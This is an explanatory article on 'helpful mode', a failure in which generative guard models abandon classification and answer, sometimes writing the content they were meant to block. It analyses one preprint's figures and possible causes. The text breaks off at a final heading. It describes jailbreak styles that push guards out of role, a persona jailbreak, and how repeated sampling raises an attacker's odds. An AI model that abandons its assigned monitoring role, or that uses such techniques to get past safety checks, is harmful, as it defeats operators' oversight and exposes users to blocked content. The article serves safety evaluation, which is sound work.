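# "Helpful mode" failures: when a safety model writes the harmful content it was meant to block

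## Guard models and what "helpful mode" means

A guard model is a language model that reads each message going into or out of an AI product and labels it safe or unsafe under a written policy. "Helpful mode" is a failure in which the guard answers the message much as a chat assistant would, instead of labelling it, and sometimes writes the harmful content it was meant to block. The name is recent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reported the behaviour in two of ten publicly available guard models.

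Companies add a guard because the main model, the assistant that users talk to, does not always refuse what it should. Keeping the guard separate also lets engineers update, calibrate and monitor it without changing the assistant, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an openly released guard, points out.

An input guard checks the user's request before it reaches the main model, so the main model doesn't have to process blocked requests. An output guard checks the main model's reply before the user sees it, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, some products use one type of guard, others use both, and a single guard can score the request and the reply in one call. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which produces its own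 guard models.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" The question is harmless, although a crude keyword filter might flag it for the word "kill".

The product inserts the question into a moderation template, a fixed wrapper of policy, delimiters and instructions, before sending it to the guard. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's widely copied guard, gave the template four parts: a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, a statement of whose messages to judge (the user's or the assistant's), the conversation itself, and the format of the answer. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* puts the conversation between begin and end markers, then instructs the guard to assess only the last message. The first line of the answer must read "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe",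 another line must list the violated categories. The guard therefore receives a long block of text, mostly about policy, with a short question about a laptop in the middle.

The guard then writes its verdict, which in this case is the single word "safe".

Next, code called a parser turns the guard's output into a decision. This code can be very simple. *Llama Guard*, a documentation page for Mozilla.ai's software library any-guardrail, describes a parser that looks for the string "unsafe" in whatever the guard wrote. The text fails the check if the string is there and passes otherwise. The laptop question passes, so the product forwards it without the template to the main model, which explains how to close the program. If there is an output guard, the same steps run again with the template set to judge the assistant's message. The user sees the answer but not the guard's verdicts.

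If the guard had written "unsafe", the product would normally have rejected the request and shown an error message. Besides blocking, *HaloGuard 1.0* mentions logging a request, routing it elsewhere or escalating it.

Verdict formats vary considerably between guards. In IBM's sample code for its Granite Guardian model, "yes" means the text is risky and "no" means it is not. The WildGuard model from the Allen Institute for AI returns separate judgments on whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline cases. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, extracts Qwen3Guard's labels with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A parser written for one of these guards may be useless for another, but all such parsers assume that the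 guard's output contains a verdict.

### Guards that write and guards that only score

That assumption can fail because most of the guards above are generative, meaning they write their verdict the way a chat model writes a reply. *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Microsoft's catalogue entry for a later version of Meta's guard, describes the model as one that "acts as an LLM" (large language model).

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. In the original Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so a basic verdict takes only one step. Training makes those two tokens very likely at the position where the verdict belongs, but the other tokens can still be picked. The template doesn't rule them out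 either, because its formatting instructions are just more input text. For example, NVIDIA's template for one of its Nemotron guards, which Artificial Analysis reprints, includes an instruction to write only the required data structure. The model usually does so, but the instruction can't guarantee it. If the first token is the opening word of an answer, the most likely next tokens are the rest of that answer.

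The alternative is a classification head, an output layer that returns scores for a fixed set of labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) makes for a clean comparison, because Alibaba's Qwen team built guards of both kinds from the same family of base models. Generative Qwen3Guard writes its labels. Stream Qwen3Guard, which can check a reply token by token while the main model is still writing, works differently:

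1. The base model reads the text and produces a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that encodes what it has read so far.
2. The head multiplies this vector by matrices of learned weights, with a normalising step in between, to get one score per label.
3. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The head outputs three numbers, one each for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and a second set with one number for each category of harm. A hostile request may well push the numbers towards the wrong label, but the head cannot generate text whatever the input, so helpful mode is impossible for a guard that the software reads in this way.

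Developers build generative guards largely because they are adaptable. A generative guard takes its policy from the template, so an operator can change the policy by rewriting a few lines, whereas adding labels to a classification head requires more training. Inan and colleagues tested this on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the template, and 0.872 when the template also included descriptions and a few worked examples. These gains were modest, but they required no retraining. They also depend on the guard's ability to follow written instructions, and the text under review can contain instructions too.

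Operators can use a generative guard without letting it write anything. Inan and colleagues note that a score can be taken directly from the probability of the first token. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, compares the probabilities of the two label tokens at the position where the label belongs. It also records their sum, the verdict probability. This is close to 1 when a guard is working properly, and the study treats any other value as a format failure, not a result.

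Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.15 and "safe" 0.10, with the remaining 0.75 spread over words that would begin an answer. Comparing only the two labels favours "unsafe" by 60% to 40%, which looks like an ordinary, slightly unsure verdict. But the verdict probability, the sum of the two, is only 0.25, which shows that the guard was more likely to write something else. The verdict probability can also be low because the software reads it at the wrong token. WildGuard's verdict is not the first token it generates, and the study found that a reading at the first token scores a label that has almost no probability.

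### Helpful mode and the errors around it

A guard model is in helpful mode when it answers the text under review instead of returning a verdict. The answer does not have to be harmful. A guard that explains how to close a frozen program is in helpful mode, and so is one that writes a scam. Role abandonment is a wider term for any output in which the guard no longer acts as a classifier, including incoherent text.

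Several other things can go wrong around a guard, and they are easy to confuse with this one. The examples here are all invented.

| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Helpful mode | A user asks for a scam email, and the guard writes the email. |
| False negative | A user asks for a scam email, and the guard writes "safe". |
| False positive | A user asks how to kill a frozen program, and the guard writes "unsafe". |
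| Unreadable output | A user asks for a scam email, and the guard writes "safe unsafe safe safe". |
| Jailbreak of the main model | A user hides the request for a scam email inside a role-play, and the main model writes the email. |

False negatives and false positives are still verdicts, so the parser handles them exactly as it handles correct ones. After a false negative, the main model may still refuse, and an output guard may still catch the reply. A false positive denies an innocent user an answer, and attackers can cause one deliberately. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images imperceptibly so that guards for images and text would reject them, and succeeded in up to 84% of attempts. Such rejections are a real failure of service, but the guard writes no harmful content when it makes them.

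Young argues that helpful mode is worse than a false negative because it creates harmful material that may not have existed in the request. The material is new, but whether that makes helpful mode worse depends on where the text goes. A false negative passes a harmful request to the main model, which is often the more capable writer, while a scam email written by the guard might end up in a log file that nobody opens.

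Unreadable output is harder to separate from helpful mode, because in both cases there may be no valid verdict. *ThinkGuard* (2025), a paper on guards that reason before they judge, reports several examples of messy output. Aegis Guard, a model derived from Llama Guard, padded its explanations with unrelated political material. Llama Guard 2 sometimes appended strings of repeated labels, and Llama Guard 3, when its prompt included worked examples, occasionally just repeated "unsafe". None of these guards was answering a user, but a parser that looks only for a label cannot distinguish their output from a finished scam email. Whether the software then allows the request (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed) is a separate design choice. Refusals are also hard to classify. A guard that writes "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is replying as an assistant instead of giving a label, but the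 text is harmless and a parser that matches keywords may count it as a block.

The Qwen team defines a jailbreak as content that explicitly tries to override a model's system prompt or conditioning, and treats it as a category of unsafe request. A working input guard should label such a request unsafe and block it. When a jailbreak of the main model succeeds, the assistant does its usual job of writing for a user, but on a request it should have refused. In helpful mode, the guard model does the writing, though it should not be writing for users at all. Young's phrase, a "helpful mode" jailbreak, blurs this distinction slightly, and one prompt could in principle cause both failures.

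### When the failure does harm

A guard that has dropped its role has not yet hurt anyone. For its text to do harm, three conditions have to hold together:

1. The guard abandons its role.
2. What it then writes is harmful.
3. The text reaches someone or changes a decision.

The second condition is plausible. Inan and colleagues warned in 2023 that Llama Guard might produce unethical or unsafe language if someone prompted it as a chat model, mainly because it had received no safety training for chat. Main models usually get that training, so a guard in helpful mode may be a less safe assistant than the model it protects, though the warning alone doesn't establish how often this happens.

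The third condition depends on the product around the guard, and designs vary widely. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. In the simplest, the product shows a fixed refusal whenever the guard's label signals a risk and ignores any other text from the guard. In the second, the refusal includes the guard's explanation, so the user sees the guard's own words. In the third, which Huang and colleagues propose, the guard acts as an advisor. When it flags a risk, the product places its label and explanation before the user's request and sends everything to the main model to answer. This design is meant to reduce needless refusals and is sensible for that purpose, but it also puts the guard's text directly into the main model's prompt. The guard's text can also be passed on less deliberately. For example, the any-guardrail library returns the guard's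 raw output in a field named "explanation", and the application's developer decides what to do with it.

The three conditions combine into a product:

P(harm) = P(role abandoned) × P(harmful, given abandoned) × P(text has an effect, given harmful)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the formula does not assume that the three are independent. However, all three must describe the same traffic. For example, a rate of role abandonment from hostile prompts should not be combined with a rate of harmful text from ordinary customer chats.

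Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guard abandons its role on 2% of the harmful requests that reach it, that a quarter of the resulting texts are harmful, and that a tenth of those have an effect. The share of harmful requests that lead to an effect is then 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 50 in every 100,000. If the product started showing the guard's explanations to users, and the last factor rose from 10% to 90%, the count would rise from 50 to 450 with no change in the guard.

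The product leaves out harm from what the main model writes after the guard fails to stop a request. A guard may respond to a harmful request with harmless chatter, and the parser may let the request through because the response doesn't contain "unsafe". Any harm in the main model's answer should be counted with the requests the guard failed to stop, not with the text the guard wrote.

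## The study that reported the failure, and what its numbers show

Richard J. Young found helpful mode while working on a November 2025 preprint that mainly tested whether guards that do well on published collections of attacks also do well on attacks that are new to them. He covers helpful mode in one short subsection, with one percentage for each of the two affected guards, and gives four examples in an appendix. Nobody appears to have published a second measurement.

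### How Young ran the test

Young tested ten guards that anyone can download. Two came from Meta, two from Google, two from IBM and one each from NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. The tenth was a community version of Llama Guard. The two that went into helpful mode were NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of learned weights.

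Every guard received the same 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets, including JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and TrustAIRLab's collection of jailbreaks found online. Young wrote the other 145. Many of his prompts avoid openly harmful words and present a doubtful request as part of respectable work, such as a company's security test or a student's research project. In total, 510 prompts were harmless and 935 were prompts a guard should block.

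Young gave each guard each prompt once, with no earlier conversation, capped the output at 128 tokens (roughly 100 English words), and set the temperature to 0.1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1/temperature, here the tenth power, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A token that was slightly more likely than the others therefore becomes much more likely.

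Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.4 and the opening word of an answer 0.3. Counting only these two tokens, the software would pick the answer's opening word 43% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, it would do so only about 5% of the time, because (0.3/0.4)¹⁰ is about 0.056. So in most of the helpful-mode replies in this test, an answer was probably the guard's most likely output, or close to it.

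A rule-based parser then searched each output for a verdict and recorded "unknown" if it found none. An automated check also looked for long, conversational outputs, which Young counted as helpful mode. It flagged 13.6% of responses from Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2-5B. Young reports no such behaviour in the other eight guards.

### The four printed replies

| Guard | The request | What the guard wrote | Was the request harmful? | Was the reply harmful? |
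|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | A role-play in which a customer claims a special status that overrides the returns policy | A polite customer-service message asking for the order number | Barely | No |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | A sample fake news article, supposedly for a journalism class | The start of an article about coffee making people immortal | Borderline | Barely |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | A familiar type of jailbreak that gives the model an unrestricted persona | An announcement, in that persona, that it was willing to break rules | Yes | Not by itself |
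| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | A question about how a business verifies financial transactions | A generic description of a verification process | Not in most settings | No |

All four examples clearly show a guard abandoning its role, but they are much weaker evidence of harm. The customer in the returns example is trying to manipulate someone, but the guard has no access to a shop's orders and can't refund anything. The question about financial transactions would be ordinary in many products, and "safe" would have been a defensible verdict. In the news example, the guard did write what the user asked for, which a strict disinformation policy would forbid, but few people are likely to act on a story about coffee and immortality.

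The persona example is the most worrying, even though the reply contains no usable information, because the guard adopted the persona instead of flagging the request. A user who could keep talking to it might get something worse. Young tested only single messages, so he did not find out whether that would happen.

Young writes that, in helpful mode, the guard generated "the very content it should have blocked". The news article fits that description, but little else among the printed examples does. He also mentions social engineering scripts, instructions for activities the guard should have refused, and proposals for dubious business schemes, which all sound more serious. He withheld his detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, which is also a good reason not to print the worst replies. But he doesn't report how many replies were harmful, which he could have done without enabling misuse.

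Some of his descriptions are also hard to reconcile with the 128-token cap, which allows about 100 words. He refers to "complete disinformation articles formatted for publication", but 100 words is only enough for a headline and a few short paragraphs, so the articles were either very short or cut off. Their length doesn't affect whether the guard abandoned its role, but it does affect how useful the text would be to a criminal, because a scam email fits in 100 words and instructions for anything complicated usually don't.

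### What the two percentages count

Young gives the rates as shares of "responses". If that means all 1,445 responses from each guard, the check flagged about 197 from Nemotron-Safety-8B and about 160 from Granite Guardian 3.2-5B. The usual 95% sampling margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p among n responses, is then 1.8 percentage points for Nemotron and 1.6 for Granite Guardian, so a handful of odd outputs can't explain either rate.

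These margins assume that the prompts are independent, and many of them probably aren't. Young took 401 jailbreaks from TrustAIRLab and 299 from a dataset by a user called jackhhao. *AprielGuard* (2025), a report from the software company ServiceNow on its own guard, notes that jackhhao's jailbreaks come from the same collection of online prompts. That would give 700 of the 935 harmful prompts a common origin, and such collections tend to contain many variants of the same few jailbreaks. If one popular jailbreak sends a guard into helpful mode, its variants could add dozens of flagged replies. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than these margins, though it's hard to say by how much.

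The automated check worries me less for its principle than for its likely errors.

Length and a chatty tone are reasonable signs of helpful mode, but a guard that gives the right verdict with a long explanation might show them too. Young's example of correct output from Qwen3Guard is a label followed by a sentence of explanation. A polite refusal could also trigger the check, while a one-line answer might be too short to do so. Young looked at a sample by hand and found that it confirmed the pattern, but he did not check every flagged reply. If one in ten were actually verdicts, the count for Nemotron-Safety-8B would fall from 197 to about 177.

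Even a perfect count would cover only one of the three conditions for harm, that the guard abandons its role. The rates don't show how many of the replies were harmful, and four hand-picked examples are not enough to estimate it. The rates also come from a set of prompts in which 65% were harmful, many of them jailbreaks. A shop's chatbot would normally receive far fewer harmful prompts, so an operator shouldn't expect 13.6% of ordinary traffic to make the guard abandon its role.

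Nemotron-Safety-8B made other mistakes more often than it went into "helpful mode". It blocked 44.8% of the 935 harmful prompts and failed to block about 516. Even if all 197 flagged replies were answers to harmful prompts, at least 319 of these failures had some other cause. Most were presumably plain false negatives.

### Conflicting figures for Granite Guardian

Young writes that Granite Guardian 3.2-5B allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, which would mean it blocked 87.5% if every output were either a block or an allow. But his main results table shows that it blocked 49.9%, and a figure caption gives the share it missed as 51%.

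Unparsed outputs could explain most of the conflict. If the 12.5% covers only outputs with a readable "allow" verdict, while the table counts anything other than a correct block as an error, then the remaining 37.6% of harmful prompts would have received no readable verdict. Of the harmless prompts, the guard passed 65.7% and wrongly blocked 25.7%, which leaves 8.6% unaccounted for. The two groups together would be about 395 outputs, more than a quarter of the total.

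Other figures in the preprint give this reading some support. Young lists total errors and false negatives separately for each type of attack, and the total is always higher. On a harmful prompt, an error that isn't a false negative can only be a missing verdict.

ServiceNow's results also fit this reading. *AprielGuard* reports that Granite Guardian 3.2-5B caught 79% of the jailbreaks in a larger sample from TrustAIRLab. In Young's test, the guard blocked 49.9% of the harmful prompts. If the reading above is right, it gave a verdict on only 62.4% of them, so it blocked 80% of the prompts it judged. The two sets of prompts differ, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the guard judged about as well as usual when it gave a verdict. For IBM's larger Granite Guardian 3.3-8B, the two studies roughly agree even with no prompts excluded. It caught 77% of the TrustAIRLab jailbreaks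 in ServiceNow's test and blocked 77.1% of all the harmful prompts in Young's.

Counting unparsed outputs doesn't make the figure caption correct, however, because Young defines the 51% there as harmful prompts that the guard incorrectly allowed. Helpful mode can't account for all the missing verdicts either. There were about 160 helpful-mode replies, so at least 235 of the 395 unreadable outputs must have been something else, such as repeated labels, incoherent text or valid verdicts that the parser didn't recognise. If many were valid verdicts, parsing errors explain part of the guard's poor score. Young lists parsing as a possible source of error.

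When Young varied the moderation template, between 13% and 21% of Nemotron-Safety-8B's outputs had no readable verdict, so helpful mode could account for a large part of those outputs.

### Why the "best generaliser" still went into helpful mode

Young also calls Granite Guardian 3.2-5B the best of the group at generalising, because its accuracy fell least from the public prompts to the ones he wrote himself.

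| Guard | Correct on public prompts | Correct on Young's prompts | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |

A guard model can have a small drop and still be inaccurate. A guard that flipped a coin would score about 50% on both sets, so its drop would be smaller than that of any model in the table. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B started at 56.2%, close to chance, so its score had little room to fall.

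The measure also doesn't show how often a guard goes into helpful mode. If this happens equally often on both sets of prompts, the resulting errors lower both scores by the same amount and don't affect the difference between them. A guard can therefore have the smallest drop in score even if it answers one prompt in nine.

First place is uncertain too, because the smaller set has only 145 prompts. A 95% interval for the 6.5-point drop runs from about −2 to 15 points, so the guard may not have got worse at all, or may have got worse by more than Llama Guard 3 1B did. Qwen3Guard's drop of 57.2 points is far too large to be due to chance. But Young wrote the new prompts in styles he expected to work, and he acknowledges that this may have biased the comparison.

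This part of the preprint contains other slips. In two illustrations Young contrasts 91% accuracy on public prompts with 24% on his own and calls it a gap of 67 points, but none of the guards he lists has a gap that large. The 91% matches Qwen3Guard's score on public prompts and the 24% matches Nemotron-Safety-8B's score on new ones, so he seems to have combined one guard's best result with another's worst. He also writes that all ten guards did worse on his prompts, but his table of these results lists only nine. The acknowledgements still have a placeholder for an institution's name. These slips don't cast doubt on the four printed replies, but they are a reason to be careful with percentages that nobody else has checked.

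### Reception and later tests

Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, now lists the failure in its vulnerability database as *Guardrail Helpful Mode Jailbreak*. The entry restates the preprint without confirming it, and the company notes that independent reproduction "is not documented".

The entry also introduces errors. Promptfoo describes the 13.6% and 11.1% as shares of "novel adversarial prompts", but Young does not. He wrote only 145 new prompts, and no whole number of replies out of 145 gives either percentage. A count of 19 would be 13.1% and 20 would be 13.8%, while 16 would be 11.0% and 17 would be 11.7%. Promptfoo also suggests that larger models are more prone to this kind of role confusion, but Young's finding about size concerned accuracy. Of the two IBM guards he tested, he reports helpful mode only in the smaller one.

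Young says that organisations deploying the tested guards heard about the findings before publication. Neither NVIDIA nor IBM seems to have responded in public.

Other researchers have since tested the same guards or newer ones, but mainly for accuracy. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 35 guards, using each one's published prompt format. One was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3, which appears to be the NVIDIA guard that Young tested under a shorter name. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), NVIDIA built this guard on a chat model, which fits Young's guess that helpful mode is left over from chat training.

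In this comparison the NVIDIA guard caught 85% of 4,417 English prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions, and 60% of the attacks in another benchmark, S-Eval. Both figures are well above the 44.8% that Young found, although the prompts were different. But Oblakov and colleagues graded each guard only on prompts for which it returned a usable verdict, so a helpful-mode reply would not count toward the score. A guard that gave such replies to one prompt in seven could score the same as one that never did. NVIDIA's newer Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety caught 83% of the injections and 65% of the S-Eval attacks under the same rule, so those scores don't show whether it still has the problem.

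The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from a different guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small generative model that writes a one-word verdict. Oblakov and colleagues, who built it, ran it on 2,777 inputs from the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset and checked which token in its whole vocabulary was most likely. It was "safe" or "unsafe" every time, so the true failure rate on similar inputs is probably below about 0.1%. The rate might be higher on prompts that disguise a request the way Young's do.

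IBM's guards have had similar retests. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that Granite Guardian 3.3-8B, with its native template, did well on straightforward harmful requests but wrongly flagged 54.9% of 532 harmless items from the BeaverTails dataset. These errors were still verdicts. In ServiceNow's test, the affected 3.2-5B model caught 79% of the jailbreaks, but that score alone doesn't show whether the guard labelled the rest safe or answered them.

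## What fine-tuning leaves behind in a guard model

Developers usually make a generative guard by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Each example pairs a filled-in moderation template with the correct verdict. Developers may start from a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text from a huge collection of documents, or from a chat model, which has also been trained to answer users.

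This training adds a skill but doesn't necessarily remove the old ones. IBM fine-tuned its Granite Guardian models on English data only, but they also did well on tests in French, German, Italian and Spanish. In IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the project's leader, Prasanna Sattigeri, attributes this to the multilingual model his team started with. A guard model can presumably keep its ability to answer questions in the same way, even after it is trained to give verdicts.

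### Why the first token matters so much

Call the guard's whole input x, including the template and the text under review, and call its output y, a series of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. The probability of the output is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × ∏ₜ₌₂ᵀ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In words, it is the probability of the first token, times the probability of each later token given everything before it.

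Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the correct verdict more likely. If the correct verdict is "unsafe" followed by a category code, training raises the probability that the output starts with "unsafe" and that the code comes next. No verdict begins with "Sure", so no training example covers what should follow it. The same weights produce every prediction, so the probabilities of what follows "Sure" may shift as a side effect, but nothing in the training steers them towards a verdict.

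Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model opens its reply to some request with "Sure" 80% of the time, and that 90% of those replies go on to give a full answer. The probability of a full answer that starts with "Sure" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Guard training might cut the probability of opening with "Sure" to 0.001 and leave the 90% figure roughly unchanged. The probability of a full answer that starts this way then falls to about 0.0009, and the guard looks reliable. But if an unusual prompt raises the probability of opening with "Sure" to 0.6, the probability of such an answer rises to about 0.54.

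The guard also keeps the vocabulary it would need to write harmful content. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B*, the documentation page for the smallest guard in Young's test, the model can produce about 128,000 tokens and uses only 20 of them for its verdicts.

NVIDIA's guard shows how little of a model this training may touch. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025), the documentation page for the guard Young tested, the company started from Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes the original weights and adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

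W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is an original matrix, and B and A are two narrow matrices learned in training. The rank r, their shared inner dimension, limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its strength. NVIDIA chose a rank of 8 and corrected only two matrices in each layer, both in the attention mechanism, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 3.4 million trained numbers, or 0.04% of the model's 8.03 billion.

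This small correction turns a chatbot into a classifier on most prompts, but it leaves the underlying chat model intact. NVIDIA offers the correction as a separate download, and anyone who runs the model without it has Meta's chat model again. NVIDIA's sample code also sends the filled-in template as a user's message, so the guard writes its verdict where the chat model would write its reply.

### What a low temperature hides

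At Young's temperature of 0.1, a guard that could begin with either an answer or a verdict nearly always writes the more likely one. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.6 and the verdict 0.4, the low temperature raises the odds of "Sure" from 1.5:1 to about 58:1, so the guard answers about 98% of the time. If the probabilities are swapped, it answers about 2% of the time. Most prompts therefore fail almost always or almost never, so the rates of 13.6% and 11.1% that Young found mostly measure the share of his prompts that fail, not the chance of failure per attempt.

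This matters if an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.4 and the verdict 0.6. Ten attempts have about a 16% chance of producing at least one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and over 99% at a temperature of 1. The sample code in IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, the documentation page for the other affected guard, always picks the most likely token, so resending an identical prompt doesn't help an attacker.

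A low temperature can also make a guard look better than it is. Suppose the verdict has a probability of 0.4, while "Sure" and "Here" have 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1, the guard starts to answer the prompt 60% of the time. At 0.1, it gives the verdict about 90% of the time, because a low temperature favors the most likely option and each of the two openings is less likely than the verdict. Operators who use a higher temperature than Young did might therefore see helpful mode on prompts that passed his test.

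### Young's explanation and the ten guards

Young suspects that helpful mode comes from the guards' earlier training as general-purpose assistants. He suggests that certain prompts can bring the old behaviour back if the safety fine-tuning isn't robust enough, and that models trained from scratch as classifiers may be less prone to helpful mode. He doesn't say which models the ten guards started from.

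If he is right, guards built from chat models should go into helpful mode more often than guards built from pretrained ones.

| Guard | Starting model | Pretrained or chat? | How the developer made it | Helpful mode reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Chat | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Yes |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Probably chat | Pruning and retraining | Yes |
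| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Pretrained | Fine-tuning | No |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Pretrained | Fine-tuning | No |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | A Granite model | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No |
| WildGuard-7B | Mistral 7B | Unconfirmed | Fine-tuning | No |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | A Qwen3 model | Unconfirmed | Fine-tuning | No |
| ShieldGemma 9B | A Gemma model | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No |
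| ShieldGemma 2B | A Gemma model | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Fine-tuning | No |

The top four rows fit Young's explanation. Neither of Meta's two guards went into helpful mode, and Meta's pages for them, *Llama Guard 3 1B* and *Llama Guard 3 8B*, both list a pretrained Llama as the starting model. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B is marked "Probably chat" because IBM made an older version, 3.0, by fine-tuning the chat model Granite 3.0 8B Instruct, according to IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* (2024). The 5B guard descends from version 3.1, which most likely has a similar origin.

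Four guards are very few, though, and the other six could overturn the pattern. If helpful mode affected two of the ten guards at random, the chance that both were built from chat models would depend on how those six were built. If all six came from pretrained models, there would be only two chat-built guards, and the chance would be 1 in 45, or about 2%, which would make the pattern decent evidence for Young. If all six came from chat models, there would be eight chat-built guards, and the chance would be 28 in 45, or 62%, so luck alone would probably produce the pattern.

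Granite Guardian 3.3-8B is the most informative of the six. If IBM built it from a chat model, as it did version 3.0, then a chat-built guard from the same company stayed in role on the same 1,445 prompts. Starting from a chat model would then not be enough to cause helpful mode, and Young would have to rely more on the other half of his explanation, weak safety fine-tuning. That half is hard to test because helpful mode is the main sign that the fine-tuning was weak. WildGuard could be a similar case. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) lists WildGuard's starting model as Mistral 7B but doesn't specify the pretrained or the chat version.

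The two kinds of starting model also differ less than they seem to. Pretraining data contains many questions followed by answers, so a guard built from a pretrained model can answer questions too, though less fluently. Young's comparison is with models trained from scratch as classifiers, and none of the guards whose origins are clear was trained that way.

A cleaner test would train two guards on the same verdicts, one from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and one from its chat version, and then give Young's prompts to both. With NVIDIA's LoRA settings, this would take little compute. A new test of NVIDIA's own guards would also help. The company used the same method for a smaller guard, described in NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-content-safety*, starting from the chat version of Google's Gemma 3 4B. If that guard also answers prompts, the method becomes a more likely cause than anything peculiar to Llama.

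Even if every guard built from a chat model showed helpful mode and no other guard did, chat ancestry might not be the cause. The cause could be something else, such as errors in the moderation templates Young used. For Granite Guardian 3.2-5B, the way the guard was built suggests a cause other than chat ancestry.

### Pruning as a rival explanation

IBM made Granite Guardian 3.2-5B by cutting down its finished 8B guard, version 3.1, rather than training it directly from a general-purpose model. IBM Research describes the cut as removing redundant layers, the stacked stages through which a language model processes its input. IBM says this removed about 30% of the model's weights, leaving 5.78 billion. The developers alternated cutting with "healing", retraining the smaller model on the original guard data to repair the damage. The result runs 1.4 times faster, and IBM Research reports no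 loss of accuracy.

To decide what to prune from Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta ran about 1,000 batches of text through the model and measured how much each layer contributed. It then kept 12 layers, thinned them, and retrained what was left. IBM may have used different measurements, but any such method depends on the texts used for measuring. A layer that matters only for strange prompts will look redundant if the sample contains few of them. If that layer helped to keep the guard writing verdicts during a role-play, cutting it would barely affect ordinary benchmark scores but could still cause helpful mode on jailbreaks.

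This too is only a hypothesis, and IBM's accuracy figures can't settle it. GuardBench, an independent comparison of guards, ranked the pruned model third, behind the 8B versions 3.1 and 3.0. That suggests pruning did little damage to its accuracy, but an accuracy ranking doesn't show how the guard behaves when it gives no verdict. Young cites research on "safety layers", a small set of layers that seem to account for much of a chat model's safety behaviour, as a possible part of the explanation. He doesn't mention that IBM had removed layers from one of his two affected guards.

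Pruning cannot explain the failure of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B, which has all of its 8.03 billion weights. If pruning caused the failure in IBM's guard, NVIDIA's needs a different explanation, whereas descent from a chat model could explain both. Both causes could also act together, since pruning might weaken a guard's tendency to give verdicts and expose assistant behaviour from an earlier training stage. The layers left after pruning could still produce coherent text, as the article about coffee and immortality shows.

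Running Young's prompts on Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, the unpruned parent, would largely show whether pruning caused the failure. If the parent stays in role, pruning or the retraining that went with it is probably the cause. If the parent answers as often as the 5B guard does, pruning is irrelevant. Granite Guardian 3.3-8B did stay in role, but it is a poor substitute for the parent because it is a later version and may differ in other ways.

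Meta's pruned guard makes an odd comparison because Meta also cut its output layer down to the 20 tokens that verdicts use, so it can't write "Sure" whatever its other layers do. The pruned guard is a compressed model for mobile devices, so Young probably tested the ordinary 1B version. If he did, the model's good behaviour in his test is little evidence about the effects of pruning.

### Whether a guard that answers still refuses

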